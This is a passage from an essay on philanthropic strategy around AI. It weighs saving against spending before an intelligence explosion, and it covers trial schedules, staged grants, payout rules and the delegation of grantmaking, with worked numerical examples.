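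MacAskill expects AI investments to grow quickly and donors to be able to pay AI systems to do much of the work. In the terms used here, he assumes a low or negative *c* and expects to recognise the right moment. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes the point about investment growth, because other future donors hold the same investments and their money will grow just as fast. Its other main objection is that by the time AI can do all the work, people may have lost most of their influence over what happens.

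MacAskill and the reply agree on more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill thinks the best spending now is often whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, later. The reply says that ordinary grants already do much of this, because new organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust. If so, a donor can't easily separate money that prepares for later giving from money that does good today, and 5% is probably too little.

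## Ways to keep lessons current while holding money

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for spending faster than MacAskill suggests, but even its approach would leave a large donor with at least half their money at the end of 2029. Meanwhile, the donor's lessons go out of date. Donors can slow this down, but the methods require money or staff time, and each can fail.

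### Small grants during the wait

A donor can keep making small grants, partly for the good they do and partly to learn from the results. Carol N, who wrote the reply to MacAskill, argues that the more donors give now, the more past grants they can evaluate. She also doubts that going quickly from small sums to huge ones works well. According to *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, some grantmakers are spending more this year to make the later increase less abrupt.

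How often a donor should pay for new evidence depends on how large the reserve is. Take the two programmes from the first section, and suppose a donor has $100 million to spend when the right moment comes. It comes without warning, after ten years on average. A $1 million trial reveals at once which programme is better, and that lesson has a half-life of 2.8 years. Ignoring investment returns, the results are:

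| When the donor runs trials | Average number of trials | Chance the latest result still holds | Good done, in millions of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | – | 150 |
| Once, at the start | 1 | 29% | 163 |
| Every five years | 2.5 | 60% | 176 |
| Every two years | 5.5 | 80% | 179 |
| Every year | 10.5 | 89% | 174 |
| Once, on the day of spending | 1 | 100% | 198 |

In this example, a trial every two years works well, and yearly trials cost more than they add. A single trial on the day of spending would work better than any other schedule. Regular trials are worthwhile only because real trials take time, which the donor may not have when it is time to spend. As in the earlier examples, the figures assume that a small trial can show how a programme would do with far more money.

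A donor with $10 million shouldn't copy this schedule, because the trials would use up more than half the money. Even one trial at the start would leave this donor slightly worse off than guessing would. Small donors are better off relying on evidence that others pay for, or sharing the cost of trials.

Balsa Research, a small US policy group, shows how recent evidence can become useful when conditions suddenly change. It wants to reform the Jones Act, a law that reserves shipping between US ports for American ships. In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) published in *Giving Tuesday*, Balsa notes that the latest official estimate of the law's cost dates from 2002. For two months in late 2025, it tracked all 93 ships it counted as eligible. This gave it a baseline when the government suspended the law for petroleum products in March 2026. Comparing the same fleet before and after, Balsa found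 that the American ships stayed fully employed even as dozens of foreign tankers joined the trade. Balsa typically raises about $100,000 a year, so this kind of preparation can be cheap. The letter is a fundraising appeal, though, and Congress hasn't changed the law.

### Dates on old findings

Recording when a finding was true takes almost no effort. Austin Chen, who co-founded the funding platform Manifund, wrote the questions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) for an AI safety strategy summit. He labels the numbers as correct in mid-October and notes that Anthropic had gone public by the time the post appeared in late November.

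A donor can also set a date to recheck each lesson. If they want at least an 80% chance that a lesson still holds, they should recheck it after about a third of its half-life. The 15 lessons from 2022 to 2024 suggested a half-life of roughly four to ten years, which would mean rechecking after about 15 months to three years. Between checks, the donor can give older evidence less weight, as a seller does with decaying weights or a moving window.

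Reviewing lessons on fixed dates doesn't help much when circumstances change suddenly. In mid-2026 *We need unhobbled donors* urged individuals to give quickly, partly because Anthropic had not announced a stock market listing and its employees' money would arrive late. Anthropic listed its shares within months, so a donor who planned to check that claim after a year would have missed the change. The donor would have done better to write down what the lesson depended on and check again when that changed. The essay's conclusion may still hold, because the essay also warned that employees would have to wait months after a listing before selling.

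Checking whether lessons still hold mainly takes staff time. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), explained that Coefficient Giving can't reinvestigate every grantee's need for money every few months. A funder in that position should check the lessons that affect the most money and accept that the others may go out of date.

Funders also have to record their failures in a form that others can use. In November, Young (2026) asked people to name the worst grants and mistakes of 2022 in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* Young thought regranting, which means giving other people a budget to make grants with, might be returning in the same freewheeling form. Four years is a long time to wait to collect such lessons, because people may have left or forgotten the details.

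### Rules for releasing the money

Donors can decide in advance what would make them spend. For example, a donor might promise to release a quarter of the reserve once three US states require independent audits of AI companies. A rule like this guards against the mistake Open Philanthropy made with lead poisoning, when its staff kept finding sensible reasons to gather more information.

A rule for when to release money is itself based on a lesson that can go out of date. Suppose that in January 2025, when the best score on *Humanity's Last Exam* was 8%, a donor decided to release money once a model reached 50%, expecting this to take a decade. The donor would have had to pay out by November 2026, whether or not the score had much to do with the danger they had in mind. A rule tied to an event that never happens is worse, because it can lock up the money permanently. Adding a final date prevents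 this but may force the donor to spend at a bad time.

Committing in advance to an amount may be safer than committing to particular projects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, researching safety and serving customers. Among the simple fixed-share rules Gan tested, committing before anyone knew which safety technology would be available was only slightly worse than committing afterwards, unless safety work also made AI more capable. The model isn't about donors, but a donor could similarly commit to a yearly budget and choose the projects later.

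The law already sets a minimum annual payout for some reserves. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that private foundations have to pay out only 5% a year. A foundation that paid out 5% a year while earning 7% would be 18% larger after ten years.

*Donor-advised funds*, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction for money they can grant later, have no minimum payout. The firms that hold these accounts earn fees on the money, so they have a reason to keep it invested. Reich expects newly rich AI employees to leave their money there while they begin a "philanthropic learning journey", which is the version of waiting to learn that demands the least of donors. Berger, another speaker, was less worried because he believed these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich replied that some accounts still sit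 untouched for a lifetime.

Some donors worry that their values will change during a long wait. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a constitution. This would tie the money to the donor's original values, but a detailed constitution would also tie it to the donor's outdated beliefs. The constitution should therefore state the donor's goals and specify as little as possible about how to achieve them.

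### Paying a grant in stages

With a staged grant, the donor commits some money now and decides on the rest after seeing how the project goes. Resolution (formerly Sequent), a group that does theoretical and experimental research on how to prevent misalignment, describes a 2026 example in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The group will receive $108 million unconditionally and another $52 million depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

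Staging lets Coefficient Giving base about a third of the decision on newer evidence, but this is worth little unless the funder can tell how the project is going. Suppose the last $52 million would do 2 units of good per dollar if the project was going well and 0.5 if it wasn't, with an even chance of each, while other grants do 1.5. Paying the $52 million upfront would produce 65 million units on average. Holding it back, and moving it to other grants if the project was going badly, would produce 91 million. If the funder misjudged the project a quarter of the time, that figure would fall to 81 million, only slightly more than the 78 million from giving the money to other grants from the start.

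Resolution's conditions mainly concern whether it can use the money. It could hire excellent researchers and need a lot of computing power while working on a problem that no longer matters. To guard against this, Coefficient Giving would also need a condition about the research or the state of AI.

Conditions also make a grant less useful to its recipients, because a group unsure of its second payment may hesitate to offer long contracts. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that founders already take a big risk because funders rarely make credible promises of future money. Paying two thirds upfront probably eases this problem, but Resolution has no other funder yet.

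### Letting other people decide

Donors don't have to keep their own lessons current if they can rely on somebody who follows the field every day. Reich thinks many rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He suggests they give large sums to organisations that pool money from many donors, such as Coefficient Giving. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor also suggest that wealthy donors consider handing off much of their giving.

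Specialists have evidence that outsiders can't easily get. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving's staff have watched the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and see private information about grantees. A donor who relies on these specialists gets current knowledge without having made those grants.

The donor can keep lessons current without giving up control of the reserve. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the group behind the online forum LessWrong, lets funders follow the recommendations of evaluators with good track records and share the cost of projects with other funders. Funders promise nothing in advance and can leave at any time. But the donor still has to judge the evaluators, and a good record from 2023 may be weak evidence of good judgement in 2027.

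There may also be too few specialists. Julian Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million. If AI safety received $10 billion a year, a quarter of the new AI philanthropy that Berger considers possible, the field would need 100 to 330 people each directing that much. Muehlhauser says that when Coefficient Giving hires one grantmaker too few, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year.

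The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to understand. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million immediately. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want to diversify their funding, some are waiting for staff to look at them, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. He added that the new staff will spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders, which takes longer than answering applications.

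Alexander's objection is strongest for groups that funders already know well. For these groups, the extra evidence from a long investigation may be worth less than what is lost during the delay. Funders may be starting to agree, since Hazell said in June that AI safety grantmakers were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

If many donors follow the same few advisers, they will share the same outdated lessons. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that large advisory groups average out their donors' views and leave unusual projects unfunded. It suggests that individuals back projects that large funders are too slow or cautious to start, so that large funders can expand them later. Some grantees also need money from particular sources. The essay says that METR, for instance, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation because METR needs to be independent of the companies it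 evaluates.

### The 2026 argument over when to spend

The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, listed whether to give now or invest and give later as a topic for its Funding Strategy Week in 2025. The question had become much more urgent by the next Funding Strategy Week.

MacAskill makes the best case for holding money back. In the episode with Davidson, he argues that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. He thinks they should then spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when they can hire AI systems instead of people and so avoid the slow work of building organisations. He expects many prices to shift, with exceptional bargains for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. These donors could, for example, have AI systems research defences against biological weapons,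 interpretability, or neglected areas of philosophy. He considers the case much weaker for small donors.

Carol N's best reply is that other donors' money will grow too. She imagines a donor who gives $1 billion this year and provides half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the $1 billion to grow to $10 billion, $100 billion a year of other people's giving, also invested in AI, will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will have fallen from 50% to 1%.

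This depends on how much of the new money goes to the same work. If only 1% of it did, other donors would give $10 billion and the donor who waited would still supply half the funding. So donors should be most willing to wait if they support something that newly rich donors will neglect. Those donors probably won't neglect AI safety, because many of them work at AI companies and worry about AI's risks.

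Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, is much harsher. A commenter on the reply to MacAskill quotes him as saying that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible to help it go well. He argues that money will do far less good afterwards, because people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. But he thinks donors can hedge across different futures. Reich adds that if AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need charitable money.

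Carol N traces much of the disagreement to what MacAskill wants the money to achieve. He thinks that if humanity survives, the future could be anywhere from mediocre to extraordinarily good, and that steering it towards the best outcomes may matter more than preventing extinction. Money for that purpose can do a lot of good during or after the intelligence explosion, whereas funding to prevent an AI takeover is useless if it arrives too late. A donor who cares mainly about AI safety therefore has less reason to follow his advice.

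In a post featured on the EA Forum Podcast (2026), Jeff Kaufman says he and his wife are giving away a larger share of their income partly because early money can set up organisations that will spend later donations well.

Recent history doesn't settle the argument. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thinks Trammell's advice to save has aged very well, because if people had followed it, they might have put aside much of FTX's money. But saving would have helped only if someone had moved the money out of FTX before it collapsed, and much of that money belonged to FTX's customers.

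A reserve held in AI shares has a similar weakness. Chen asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major funders such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash would shrink most AI safety funding at once.

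An extra dollar would be about five times as effective if total funding fell by 80%, according to Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb. A donor who had kept some money out of AI shares could then do a lot of good. Another of Chen's commenters pointed out that funding might matter less in that situation, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Slower progress would reduce the donor's advantage but also give them more time to use the money.

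### Whether AI will make late learning cheap

If AI systems can soon review a field's evidence, compare hundreds of projects and run studies in a day, a donor has little reason to pay for the same knowledge now. In the earlier example, the donor could run the trial on the day of spending, and regular trials before then would be a waste. Money kept until then would also be more valuable, because the donor could choose better.

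AI can already do some of the work of keeping lessons current. One of the people Chen consulted said that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting and suggested using them to estimate the chance of an AI crash. Resolution plans to buy large amounts of AI reasoning for its research because it believes the best systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems.

MacAskill himself raises the most serious weakness in the idea. In the Forethought episode with Davidson, he worries that learning to give well at a large scale may require a series of real-world experiences that no amount of AI thinking can speed up. Carol N points out that building new organisations also takes time, and a commenter on her post adds that growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories do too.

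Suppose a study of a training programme takes two years, with six months for planning and analysis and 18 months of waiting to see what the trainees do. If AI makes the planning and analysis ten times as fast, the study still takes 18.6 months. Its findings describe conditions at the start, so if they have a half-life of two years, there is a 58% chance they still hold when the study ends. But AI that speeds up research will probably also speed up change. If the half-life fell to three months, the findings would have about a 1% chance of still holding, and the donor would learn almost nothing useful.

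AI would help much more with questions that computers can answer without waiting for people. A six-month comparison of interpretability methods might take 18 days if AI made the work ten times faster. Even if such results had a half-life of three months, this one would have an 87% chance of still holding when the comparison ended. Learning later may therefore be quick for some technical research but still slow for training, advocacy and new institutions.

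Donors also have to decide and pay before their lessons go out of date. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution, which is fast for such a large sum. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. If lessons had a three-month half-life, a lesson would have a 73% chance of still being valid after six weeks but only a 25% chance after six months. AI could shorten the investigation, but boards, lawyers and banks would still need time unless the donor had made arrangements with them in advance.

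Donors may also be unable to buy all the AI labour they want. In Gan's model, a regulator can require an AI company to move computing power from customers to safety research, and under the main assumptions customers give up more early on than later. A donor who had saved money to hire AI systems would be one of those customers. The extra safety research might achieve much of what the donor wanted, but the donor would have less say in it.

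Even when analysis is cheap, donors still have to decide whom to trust. A donor who hands decisions to AI systems during an intelligence explosion depends on those systems being aligned, which may be the problem the money was supposed to solve. Carol N prefers to expand the use of AI for good causes while people still have some control over it. Donors could start by funding small projects that rely heavily on AI labour and having people check the results. That would cost far less than spending the whole reserve now, and donors would learn which tasks they could safely hand over later.
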